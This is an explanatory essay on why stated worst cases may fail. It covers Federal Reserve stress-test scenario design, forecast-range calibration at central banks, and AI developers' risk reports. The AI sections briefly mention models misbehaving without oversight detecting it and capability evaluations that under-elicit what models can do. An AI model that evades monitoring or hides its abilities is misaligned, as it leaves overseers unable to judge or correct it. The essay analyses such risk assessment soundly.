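# Why Stated Worst Cases in AI Risk Assessments May Fail to Bound Reality: Lessons from Bank Stress Tests and Forecast Checks

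## What a stated worst case claims

Bank supervisors, central banks and developers of artificial intelligence all publish assessments of how badly things could go. Each assessment rests on a stated worst case, which is the most severe outcome or condition that the publisher says it has allowed for. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, reported that all 32 large banks in its annual test would have kept enough capital through a hypothetical recession with 10% unemployment. In August the AI developer Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its own misaligned models as low, based partly on a list of eight routes to harm. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes through these routes one by one. An unemployment rate and a list of routes are different kinds of claim. Unemployment could rise above 10%, or a model could cause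 harm by a route that isn't on the list, so anyone checking afterwards whether a worst case held has to know which kind of claim it was.

### Four kinds of worst case

A stress test checks whether a bank, or a whole banking system, would survive bad conditions chosen by the tester. *Stress-testing banks*, a comparison of national practices from the Bank for International Settlements, uses the standard phrase for these conditions, "severe but plausible adverse scenarios". An adverse scenario is a hypothetical path of events that is harsher than expected, and it need not come with a probability. The tester claims only that it is harsh enough to be informative and credible enough for bankers to take seriously. An exceedance, meaning an outcome beyond a stated bound, happens here when a real variable goes past its path in the scenario, for instance when unemployment reaches 11% but the scenario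 stopped at 10%. This shows that the scenario was too mild, not that a forecast was wrong, because nobody made one. The result can also be mixed, since the Federal Reserve's scenario sets paths for 28 variables and a real recession may be worse on one of them and milder on the rest.

A quantile carries a probability, so losses should exceed the 95th percentile of their distribution one time in twenty. Forecasters often publish a pair of quantiles as a prediction interval, a range said to contain a future outcome with a given probability. A 90% interval should miss one time in ten, and a forecaster whose 90% intervals never miss has drawn them too wide. Forecasters can check their intervals by measuring coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside them, over many forecasts. If twenty independent 90% intervals are well drawn, about two should miss, and six or more would miss only about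 1% of the time. A stress test cannot be checked this way. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, note that a stress test follows a single scenario instead of summarising the whole distribution, which makes it less general but easier to trace from cause to effect.

Some worst cases are estimates of the most that an AI model can do. A developer tries a model on dangerous tasks, such as steps in making a biological weapon, and concludes that it cannot perform them. A single demonstration that it can would exceed the estimate, even if no harm followed. These estimates tend to be too low, because a test records only what the testers managed to get out of the model, and better prompts or more attempts may get more. Researchers call the process of drawing out a model's abilities elicitation. The public log of Anthropic's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026)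 includes an admission from October 2024 that some of the company's evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers, or drawing many answers and keeping the best. The company thought the risk of serious underestimation was low, but conceded that its methods could not give confident predictions about the safety buffer in its earlier policy, a margin for models scaled up sixfold.

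The list of eight routes is a different sort of claim, a claim of completeness. The routes are the pathways in a threat model, which is an account of who or what could cause harm, by which steps and with what abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes threat models more loosely as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". It also commits the company to publishing a risk report, an assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models, every three to six months. The August report's conclusion about misalignment depends on the list being complete enough that the uncovered risk, the risk from routes the threat model does not list, is also low. For this claim, an exceedance is serious harm, or a near miss, by an unlisted route. A modest incident by a ninth route is stronger evidence against completeness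 than a grave one by a listed route.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the list useful but rejects the inference from it. He argues that Anthropic's staff had these eight threats in mind when they worked out their answers, so the answers are a poor guide to how the company would handle a threat nobody had thought of. The answers would be much stronger evidence if the eight threats had been like a held-out test set in machine learning, which developers do not look at while they build. METR, an outside reviewer, had already found a gap in the company's February 2026 report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report's argument missed the possibility that AI would speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

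### Mild scenarios and wrong models

Borio and colleagues divide any stress test into four parts: the exposures under stress, the scenario, the model that maps the scenario onto an outcome, and the measure of that outcome, most often capital. The scenario and the model can fail separately. A scenario error means the assumed conditions were too mild. A consequence-model error is a mistake in the model that turns those conditions into losses or harm.

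Suppose a test assumes 10% unemployment and predicts that a bank will lose $5 billion. If unemployment reaches 13% and the bank loses $8 billion, the scenario may be the only error, since the same model might well have predicted $8 billion at 13%. If unemployment peaks at 8% and the bank still loses $8 billion, the consequence model failed, because unemployment stayed below the level the test assumed. A harsher scenario would have corrected the first error, but it would not correct a model that leaves out how the losses arise, and it might hide the omission by raising the predicted total.

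Alfaro and Drehmann (2009), in *Macro stress tests and crises*, compared the results of simple stress tests with what happened in a large sample of past banking crises. The great majority of scenarios drawn from historical data were too mild, unless the economy was already weak before the crisis. The models' structural assumptions also failed to match the path of economic output around many of the crises.

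A consequence model can affect the stated worst case even when no crisis tests it. RegReport's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025) reports that the banks' aggregate capital ratio fell by 1.8 percentage points in the Federal Reserve's 2025 exercise, less than in recent years, and that the Fed attributed part of the difference to "unintended volatility in the models". In 2026 the fall was 1.6 points, and for 2027 the Fed plans to use loss models that take account of public comments. The 1.6-point figure reflects both the banks and the models, without showing how much is due to each.

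AI assessments can make the same two kinds of error. A developer makes a scenario error when it assumes too weak a model or too little access. It can also assume the right model and access but wrongly believe that its monitoring would catch the model misbehaving.

### Why a passed test reads as a bound

Supervisors say explicitly that their stress scenarios are not predictions. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* states several times that neither the mild baseline nor the severe recession is a forecast. The Fed tested banks against one hypothetical recession, with specified paths for specified variables, but headlines about the result left out that condition. The Fed's own press release headline said the test "confirms" that large banks are well placed to weather "a severe recession". The headline in the ABA Banking Journal (2026), a trade publication, said large banks "can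 withstand economic shock". Both texts mention that the scenario is "hypothetical" only in the body.

Treating a pass as a bound is partly justified. Surviving a harsh test is good evidence that a bank would survive milder versions of the same trouble, as long as losses rise with severity. For example, a bank that can survive 10% unemployment should also survive 8%. The inference doesn't hold when the real trouble is of a different kind. Interest rates fall in the 2026 scenario, so a pass is poor evidence that a bank could withstand a rise in rates.

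Official use adds to the impression, because the Federal Reserve relies on the results, in part, to set capital requirements, so the scenario helps define how much capital is enough. The International Monetary Fund drew the broad conclusion itself when it wrote about Iceland on 19 August 2008 that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient", a statement Borio and colleagues quote at the start of their paper. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed that October. Research by Borio and Drehmann, summarised in Central Banking's *Measuring financial stability*, warned that relying heavily on such tests can lull policymakers into a false sense of security.

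### The chance that the argument is wrong

AI developers mostly have to rely on argument, whereas bank supervisors run a loss model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Under Anthropic's policy, developers should make something close to a safety case, "a strong argument" that their systems will not commit sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe.

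Arguments can be wrong, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what that possibility does to the number at the end of one. Their test case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. When experts put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the figure is really the probability given that their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for the argument being sound, and P(X|A) for the probability of X given A. The probability that a reader needs is then

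P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

and the experts have supplied only P(X|A).

Suppose an assessment states a risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.99 × 1 in a million, or 0.99 in a million, to the overall risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 1 in 1,000, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the stated risk, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the experts refined their estimate to 1 in a billion, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million.

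The correction matters only when the stated risk is very small. If the experts had said 1 in 10, the same two assumptions would leave the total just under 1 in 10. A very small stated risk also has almost no room to fall, which answers the objection that extra uncertainty could as easily lower the risk as raise it.

Ord and colleagues gathered some rough evidence on how often arguments fail. One study of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would end in retraction if every journal faced the scrutiny that the top ones do, and a paper can be badly flawed without anyone retracting it. They sort the errors by where they enter:

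- Theory: Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.
- Model: the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, having left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model.
- Calculation: NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

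The Castle Bravo nuclear test comes closest to being a case where the outcome exceeded a stated worst case. Experts who knew the stakes predicted a range for the yield, and the actual yield was almost twice the top of that range.

In their collider example, a safety analysis for RHIC, a machine at Brookhaven in the United States, used a chain of about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the chain would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The safety argument did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be left on a destroyed planet to observe the outcome. Yet Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected analysis gave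 a risk below 1 in a trillion per year. A flawed safety argument therefore does not mean the machine is dangerous, because P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, can still be tiny.

In this formula, P(X|not A) is a guess and P(not A) nearly always is too, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. If the chance of a flaw stays at 1% but the risk given a flaw is 1 in 10, the total jumps to about 1,000 in a million. If the risk given a flaw is 1 in 100,000, the total is 1.1 in a million, barely above the experts' estimate. A critic who can choose this number freely can get almost any answer, so the formula cannot establish that the true risk is 11 in a million.

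The total can never be less than P(X|not A) × P(not A), however small the stated figure. Someone who adopts the stated 1 in a million as their own estimate therefore assumes either that the argument cannot fail or that the catastrophe is no likelier if it fails than if it holds. If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, this product stays below the stated risk only if P(X|not A) is under 1 in 10,000, which needs a separate argument. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the *Challenger* shuttle disaster, adds that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice.

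Doubting the method does not restore the original number. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a stated probability of 1 in a billion becomes 1 in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that their approach is mistaken and the stated figure should stand, the combined estimate is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the experts' figure. The problem is easier to see with extremely small figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup> for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, but no human reasoning is nearly that reliable.

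A second argument for the same conclusion can lower the floor if it is independent of the first. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, both fail one time in 10,000, and the total in the example drops from 11 in a million to about 1.1. Arguments that share a premise give much less protection. Anthropic's August report has such a premise, that its models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without oversight detecting it. Mowshowitz points out that, by the company's own account, many of its other claims would fail if this one did. The company did allow for some error. Its claims, taken at face value, put the risk from the eight pathways at "very low", but it settled on "low" because of increased uncertainty. This moves the estimate from P(X|A) towards P(X), though in words instead of numbers.

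## How bank supervisors build an adverse scenario

A bank supervisor has to put its worst case in numbers. Before the Federal Reserve can work out what a recession would do to a bank, it needs figures for unemployment, house prices and 26 other variables in each of 13 quarters. It takes most of them from written rules, which the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains one by one. The Fed had not yet adopted this November 2025 proposal when it settled the 2026 scenario, but the scenario follows its rules.

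### The story and the unemployment rate

The Fed starts with a narrative. Under the proposal, its outline is the same every year: a shock to financial markets causes a sharp recession. Investors suddenly become less willing to take risks, and financial firms sell assets at fire-sale prices to pay down debt. Households then spend less and businesses cut jobs. Money flows into safe government bonds, which pushes interest rates down. Unemployment insurance and ordinary monetary policy work as usual, but the authorities take no extraordinary measures to rescue the economy.

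The Fed can add a "salient risk" to the scenario, meaning a risk that looks unusually high that year. In 2024 it singled out the commercial properties that remote work threatened most. The 2025 proposal would remove a paragraph on such risks from the Fed's policy to make the scenario more predictable. The Fed concedes that this would make it less able to test for emerging dangers.

The Fed could have started from a probability instead, using a forecasting model to find an outcome with a 5% or 1% chance of happening. It considered this but kept the recession approach, partly because that approach guarantees a recession of a chosen depth. The severity of a 1% outcome also depends on the model that estimates the odds, and people tend to think of bad times in absolute terms, such as 10% unemployment. The drawback is that nobody can check the scenario by counting how often outcomes are worse,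 as they could with a quantile.

Unemployment comes next, because the Fed regards it as the best single indicator of a bad economy. It rises by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters, or to 10%, whichever gives the higher peak. If u₀ is the starting rate and r is the rise that the Fed picks from its range, then

peak = the larger of (u₀ + r) and 10%

This makes the rule harsher in good times. If unemployment starts at 3.5%, it has to rise by 6.5 points to reach 10%, but if it starts at 8%, the Fed can choose a rise of only 3 points, to 11%. Unemployment was 4.1% at the end of 2024 and 4.5% at the end of 2025, so the rise in the scenario shrank from 5.9 points to 5.5 while the peak stayed at 10%.

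The Fed wants this pattern because banks tend to take on risk in good times, when losses are low, bankers expect them to stay low, and the loans that will go bad are hard to spot. In a slump, many of those loans have already defaulted, and a much harsher test could push banks to refuse good borrowers just when the economy needs credit. Simpler rules would fail in either a slump or a boom. A scenario that always raised unemployment to 10% would barely test banks when unemployment was already near 10%, and one that always added 4 points would be mildest at the height of a boom.

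The rise is fast at first and then levels off, along a parabola. If the peak p comes after T quarters, unemployment after t quarters is

u(t) = u₀ + (p − u₀) × (2t/T − t²/T²)

In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises from 4.5% to a peak of 10% in the seventh quarter. The formula puts it at about 7.2% after two quarters, nearly halfway to the peak, which gives banks little time to adapt.

### Property, shares and the rest of the economy

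House prices need a different kind of rule because they tend to rise over the decades and do not reliably fall in recessions. The Fed assumes that the ratio of house prices to disposable income per person falls by 25% or to its early 2012 low, whichever is the bigger fall. The 25% is the average fall in three national housing slumps since 1980. The Fed also points to regional slumps in Texas in the 1980s and in New England and California in the early 1990s. House prices there fell only moderately but steeply relative to incomes, and each slump brought on a regional banking crisis. For 2026, the rule produced a fall in house prices of about 30%.

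Each year the Fed chooses how far commercial property prices fall in its scenario, within a range of 30% to 45%. In 2026 it set most of its discretionary figures in or near the upper third of their ranges and chose a 39% fall for commercial property.

A formula sets the scenario's fall in share prices at 50% plus half their percentage gain over the previous year, with the extra capped at 10 points. US shares rose 16% during 2025, so they fall 58% in the scenario. If they had dropped 16% instead, the scenario's fall would have been 42%.

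The Fed derives output, inflation and short-term interest rates by feeding the unemployment path into a small macroeconomic model, published in 2025 and built on three textbook relationships. Okun's law links higher unemployment to lower output, and gives a 4.6% fall in gross domestic product (GDP). The Phillips curve links a weak economy to lower inflation, which drops from 2.8% to 1%. A Taylor rule, which describes how a central bank sets interest rates in response to inflation and economic slack, lowers the three-month Treasury rate from 3.7% to 0.1%. In earlier years the Fed used a similar model but adjusted its results by judgement. For most market prices, the Fed prefers simple rules to models, because models of those prices can be particularly unreliable under severe stress.

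The Federal Reserve publishes quarterly data back to 2000 alongside the 2026 scenario, which allows a rough comparison with recent history.

| | 2026 scenario | Worst since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 13% (2020) |
| Fall in GDP | 4.6% | about 9% (2020) |
| Fall in house prices | 30% | 31% (2006–11) |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 39% | 39% (2007–09) |
| Fall in share prices | 58% | 48% (2007–09) |
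| Peak of the VIX, an index of expected swings in share prices | 72 | 83 (2020) |

Only the fall in share prices is clearly worse than anything in the data. The scenario is harsher than it looks in the table, because house prices fall over two years instead of five and all of these shocks happen in one recession. In 2020, house prices kept rising, but three of the six measures still went past the 2026 figures in that year alone, so it would not be very surprising if one or two of them did so again.

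The Bank of England and the European Banking Authority rely less on formulas. The Bank of England aims to make its scenario harsher as its Financial Policy Committee judges that risks are building up, as the Fed does, but without the fixed 10% floor. The European Systemic Risk Board, a separate body, writes the scenario for the European Banking Authority's test. It starts from the dangers it considers most serious at the time and sets the variables as deviations from a baseline forecast. A strong baseline therefore leaves the stressed economy in better shape, a weakness the Fed's floor avoids. According to the Fed's proposal, critics found the 2018 European test milder than the 2007–09 crisis.

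### Extra shocks for trading banks

Eight of the 32 banks trade enough to face an additional test, the global market shock, which changes more than 20,000 market prices and rates at once. The Fed applies these changes to the positions each bank held on one day and counts the entire loss in the first quarter, because markets can seize up without warning. The loss lowers the bank's capital for the rest of the test. The Fed bases the size of each change partly on how long a bank would need to sell or hedge the position. It assumes one month for government bonds and shares, for example, and three months for some complex mortgage-backed securities.

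In the 2026 scenario, the market shock contradicts the recession. Investors come to expect persistently high inflation, so commodity prices and interest rates rise, whereas in the recession interest rates fall nearly to zero. The Fed's policy allows this inconsistency because it treats the market shock as an add-on that need not match the rest of the scenario. Combining the two covers more kinds of trouble than either would alone. But the rise in rates applies to only eight banks, and only to their trading books and some other positions carried at market value. It remains an omitted risk for the other 24 banks.

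Ten banks also have to absorb the failure of a major counterparty, a firm on the other side of their derivatives and securities-financing deals. These are the same eight banks plus two that mainly look after other investors' assets. The Fed first revalues the deals using the market shock, then assumes the default of the counterparty that would cost the bank most. It also assumes that the bank loses 90% of what it was owed, a figure that one commenter asked the Fed to justify or reconsider. The Fed does not count governments with high credit ratings as possible defaulters.

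### From losses to a capital requirement

The Fed now has a scenario and needs a consequence model. It uses 21 component models, which cover loans, trading, securities, revenue and expenses. For most types of loan, the expected loss in a quarter is

loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost on default × amount owed at default

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of car loans and recovers 60% of any loan that defaults. If rising unemployment raises the quarterly probability of default from 0.5% to 2%, the expected loss for the quarter goes from $20 million to $80 million. The Fed subtracts losses like these from the bank's projected revenue over nine quarters. It assumes the bank's balance sheet stays the same size, so a bank cannot improve its result by lending less.

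The Fed keeps its models simple, leaving out many of each bank's peculiarities, so that it can compare results across banks. It acknowledges that the models may be limited because they rely on historical relationships, which a new kind of crisis might not follow.

The result feeds into a requirement called the stress capital buffer. Take a bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, which are assets scaled by how risky the rules consider them. It has $26 billion of common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first, so its capital ratio is 13%. In the scenario the ratio falls to a low of 9.5%. The Fed then adds four quarters of planned dividends, say $1 billion, or 0.5% of risk-weighted assets:

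buffer = 13% − 9.5% + 0.5% = 4%

The bank must hold this buffer on top of an ordinary minimum of 4.5%, so its total requirement is 8.5%, or $17 billion, before the surcharge on the largest banks. If its capital falls below that level, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

The buffer cannot go below 2.5%. If this bank's ratio had fallen by only 1.6 points, the aggregate decline in the 2026 test, the sum would have been 2.1% and the floor would have applied. For a bank above the floor, even small changes in the scenario affect the requirement. A change that lowered this bank's low point from 9.5% to 9% would raise its requirement by $1 billion.

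### From the draft to the final scenario

For 2026 the Fed asked the public to comment on the scenario before settling it. It published a draft on 24 October 2025 and the final version on 4 February 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) lists what moved in between. The main changes were these:

| | Draft | Final | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in share prices | 54% | 58% | Shares had risen further |
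| Fall in house prices | 29% | 30% | House prices started higher relative to income |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 40% | 39% | Prices started slightly lower |
| Rise in oil prices (market shock) | 77% | 27.9% | Hard to square with the shock to corporate bonds |
| Rise in the yield gap on certain mortgage bonds (market shock) | 0.464 points | 0.374 points | Very similar bonds faced different shocks |

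Unemployment did not change. The first three differences come from data released after August, the cutoff for the draft. The other two followed public criticism. One commenter complained that the market shock combined moves that had never happened together. The Fed kept the general design but cut the rise in oil prices, because there was more historical support for a smaller rise alongside such a large shock to corporate bonds. In the 2007–09 crisis, oil rose by a little over 20% while the gap between corporate and government bond yields widened by about as much as in the test.

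Banks can deliver many of the mortgage bonds to settle a standard type of forward contract, so the bonds and the contracts should have similar prices. The draft scenario assumed a larger price drop for the bonds than for the contracts, and the Fed agreed that this made little sense.

In their memo to the Board, *Final notice adopting the final 2026 stress test scenarios* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Fed staff judged that these two revisions did not materially affect the overall severity. A commenter had also called the paths for commercial property, corporate bonds and the VIX too severe, but the Fed kept all three at the severity it had proposed. Both revisions that followed criticism did make the test milder, as opponents of consultation would have predicted. But one round of consultation, with only five comments, is limited evidence.

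### Whether to publish the test

As well as consulting on the scenario, the Fed published the equations and coefficients of its loss models in the 2025 proposal. It offered to consult on every material change to those models and to publish a draft scenario for comment each year.

Supporters see this first as a question of fairness. As the worked example shows, the test can raise a bank's required capital by billions of dollars. One commenter argued that the models and scenarios therefore have the force of law, and that the Fed must consult on them under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules. The Fed adds the practical argument that banks that understand the test can predict their requirements and plan their lending, and that investors can better judge a bank's risks.

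Secrecy can also hide mistakes, and the first consultation revealed some. One commenter noticed a plus sign in the published macroeconomic model that should have been a minus. The Fed confirmed the error but said it was only in the document, not in the model it ran. A commenter also tried to reproduce the draft's 4.8% fall in GDP and got about 4.1%. The Fed explained that it had left out how it sets potential output and the natural rate of unemployment, and published the missing details. Neither discovery changed the scenario, but the discovery that mortgage bonds were treated inconsistently did, which is the best evidence so far that outsiders can improve the test itself.

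Opponents worry that banks will exploit the information. For some types of loan, the Fed's models assume that a bank loses the same fixed percentage of every loan that defaults. A bank that knows this could replace its loans with others in the same category that have worse collateral and pay more interest. Its real risk would rise, but the percentage the model assumes it loses on each default would stay the same. One commenter said that predictable scenarios are easier to game and give the public "false comfort" about bank capital. The model used to test the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before 2008 was also public.

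The Fed accepts that banks may adjust their portfolios to lower their requirements "perhaps without a commensurate reduction in risk". It answers that the scenarios are severe and that it keeps some freedom to change them. That answer is only partly convincing, because the same proposal narrows that freedom to make the scenarios predictable.

How much a bank can adjust to the scenario depends on when it sees it. In earlier years the Fed released the scenario by mid-February, after 31 December, the date of the balance sheets it tests. This time the banks saw the draft almost ten weeks before that date. They could not adjust to the market shock in the same way, because it used their positions on 17 October, a week before the draft came out. The Fed has proposed moving the balance-sheet date to 30 September, so if drafts still appeared in October, banks would see them only after that date. The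 loss models are a harder problem, because banks would have the equations all year.

One commenter also warned that the banks being tested could influence how severe the scenarios were. The commenter said consultation would produce repetitive scenarios tied to past events, which would be less likely to catch a danger nobody had noticed, and expected banks to sue over each step of the design. Others instead want the Fed to have less room for judgement. One argued that the Fed could still depart from its own rules without properly explaining why, which would make capital requirements volatile.

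Because of the dispute, new test results do not change banks' capital requirements for now. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced on 4 February that it would keep the existing stress capital buffers until 2027, when it plans to use the revised loss models. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that waiting would let it "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models", as quoted in regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Lisa Cook, another Board member, supported the freeze as necessary to keep the tests credible, but reserved judgement on the wider package of changes in her statement, published by the Federal Reserve (2026).

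Board member Michael Barr voted against the freeze. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) argued that consulting on the models would make the tests stagnate, and that the freeze showed this was already happening. The Fed would normally have used the 2026 test to update each bank's requirement. Under the freeze, a bank that took on more risk during 2025 keeps its old buffer, even if the 2026 test projected larger losses for it.

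## How forecast ranges are checked against outcomes

Unlike the Federal Reserve's stress scenario, many economic forecasts come with a stated probability, and so do banks' estimates of how much they could lose in a day's trading. Forecasters and banks have both kept records long enough to show that counting outcomes can establish rather little when those outcomes are rare.

### How central banks draw a range

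The Bank of England has long published its forecasts as fan charts, in which coloured bands show a range of possible outcomes that widens from the latest data onward. Its *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005) explains how the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, draws them.

The committee first chooses the centre of the fan, which is the most likely path for inflation or growth. It then sets the width. In 2005 it started from the spread of outcomes around the Bank's forecasts over the previous ten years, and adjusted this if the future looked more or less certain than the past. In February 2003, for example, it temporarily widened the charts because of the threat of war in Iraq. Finally, it decides whether the risks lean one way. If inflation seems more likely to be above the central path than below it, the committee stretches the upper half of the fan. In one illustration,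 the most likely inflation rate is 2.1% but the average of possible outcomes, weighted by probability, is 2.5%.

The full fan is a 90% prediction interval, and the Bank sets no limit on how far outside it inflation could go the other 10% of the time. For a fan with no skew, the Bank uses an ordinary bell curve, so the band is

centre ± 1.645 × σ

where σ is the standard deviation that the committee has chosen. In May 2005 it chose 0.5 percentage points for inflation nine quarters ahead, which gives a band of about 0.8 points either side of the centre.

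The Federal Reserve relies less on judgement to set the ranges around its policymakers' forecasts. David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip describe the method in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (2017). The Fed collects the errors that several official and private forecasters made over the previous 20 years and calculates their root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. The range runs from one RMSE below the policymakers' median forecast to one RMSE above it. If the forecast for growth is 2% and the RMSE is 1.5 points, the range is 0.5% to 3.5%. About 70% of outcomes should fall inside the range if future errors resemble past ones. Policymakers also report whether they see more uncertainty than usual, but their answers do not change the range.

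Both central banks base the width of their forecast ranges mainly on recent history, so a long calm spell produces a narrow range. The Bank of England's inflation fan narrowed by almost half between 1998 and 2005 as the economy became steadier. The Bank admitted that it could not confidently explain the new stability or say whether it would last.

### Counting the outcomes

The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within a forecast range. In 2005 the Bank of England counted how many outcomes had fallen in the central 30% and 50% bands of its charts.

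| Forecast | Outcomes | In the 30% band | In the 50% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year ahead | 24 | 46% | 63% |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 22 | 36% | 82% |
| GDP growth, one year ahead | 25 | 32% | 52% |
| GDP growth, two years ahead | 21 | 24% | 71% |

The one-year growth forecasts look almost perfectly calibrated. Two years ahead, too many outcomes landed in the 50% bands, which suggests that the bands were too wide. For inflation, 18 of 22 outcomes fell in a band that should have held 11. If the outcomes had been independent, a well-calibrated band would have held 18 or more of them only about 0.2% of the time.

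The forecasts were not independent, though, because the Bank makes a new one every quarter, and two successive forecasts that look two years ahead cover mostly the same events. Among 22 such forecasts, no more than three cover entirely separate periods. If the 50% bands were the right width, three independent outcomes would all land inside them one time in eight, so the evidence that the fans were too wide is much weaker than it looks.

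Coverage also throws information away. A 90% band can have perfect coverage even if every miss is on the same side. The probability integral transform keeps more of the detail by giving each outcome a score,

z = F(y)

where y is the outcome and F(y) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of y or lower. An outcome in the exact middle of the forecast distribution scores 0.5, and one above the top of the 90% band scores more than 0.95. If the forecasts are well drawn, the scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts. A pile of scores in the middle means that the ranges were too wide, and piles at both ends mean that they were too narrow. When the scores gather at one end, the forecasts leaned the wrong way.

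These scores showed a fault in the Bank's shortest growth forecasts. One quarter ahead, 12 of about 30 outcomes scored above 0.98, when a well-drawn chart would have produced fewer than one on average. The main cause was the later revision of official statistics. Statisticians raised their estimates of growth between late 1998 and the end of 2000 by 1.1 points on average, and the Bank found that such revisions explained more than three-quarters of the variance in its one-quarter errors. The Bank widened its near-term growth charts in August 2005. Anyone who checks a range against data that are later revised therefore has to decide which version to use as the outcome.

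The Bank also ran two formal tests on the scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the actual scores and an even spread. In the Bank's worked example, five outcomes score 0.35, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, and the largest gap is 0.15, which is no evidence against the forecasts. With only five outcomes, the gap would have to reach about 0.56 for the test to reject the forecasts at the usual 5% level. The other test, adapted from one by Jeremy Berkowitz, works better on small samples and partly allows for overlapping forecasts.

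Neither test gave significant evidence against the inflation charts up to five quarters ahead. Both rejected the growth charts at one to three quarters ahead, and the Berkowitz test also rejected the inflation charts at six or more quarters ahead. The Bank concluded that the charts had been a reasonably good guide, but that six years of forecasts were too few for firm conclusions.

Some outside economists thought the inflation fans were too wide, and one rival method had produced a fan about half as wide for late 2002. The Bank replied that a risk can be real without materialising, such as the risk that people stop expecting inflation to stay near its target. The reply's weakness is that no amount of stable inflation data could refute it. Still, the Bank turned out to be right to worry about large surprises.

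### The miss of 2021–23

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4% at the end of that year and then drift back towards its 2% target. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. It averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the August 2021 forecast, according to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026).

The Bank's inflation forecast errors just before the pandemic were too small to suggest a miss this large. Between 2015 and 2019, their RMSE was 0.6 points at both one and two years ahead. A 90% range based on those years alone would have extended about 1 point either side of the forecast, and the actual miss was eight times that. In 2022–25 the RMSE one year ahead rose to 3.7 points. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) plots the Bank's one-year-ahead inflation errors since 2006. The errors for 2022 were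 bunched in the far upper tail, but by 2024 errors were back within their historical range.

One outcome outside a 90% interval does not discredit the interval. The Bank's bad forecasts were not separate failures either, since one burst of inflation spoiled every forecast that covered it. The size of the miss is more damaging. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, an error of 8.2 points is nearly 14 standard deviations from the centre and should never happen. The Bank based its own fan charts on a longer record, but anyone who fits a bell curve to a quiet period will treat such a shock as practically impossible.

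### Bernanke's advice to drop the fan charts

In July 2023 the Bank of England announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, would review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) found that accuracy had worsened about as much at other central banks and among other UK forecasters as at the Bank, and judged that unusually large errors were probably inevitable. He still advised the Bank to eliminate its fan charts.

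Bernanke objected mainly to how the Bank built its fan charts. By then it based their width on its forecast errors since 2004, which is defensible as a first step but ignores any later change in the economy or in the shocks that hit it. The committee could then alter the width and skew, but Bernanke saw little or no data or analysis behind its changes, and thought they gave "a false sense of precision". The Bank also drew separate fans for inflation, growth and unemployment, although a shock to one usually moves the others. Making the fans consistent with one another would take hundreds of simulations, which he considered impractical. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts did little to communicate uncertainty.

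The Bank gave its errors from 2020 less weight because the pandemic was so unusual. That may be reasonable when estimating uncertainty for an ordinary year, but it plays down the kind of year that a worst-case bound has to cover.

Bernanke wanted the Bank to replace the charts with its record of past errors, a description of the main risks, and selected scenarios. A scenario might show what would happen if energy prices jumped, or if the committee had misunderstood how wages respond to inflation.

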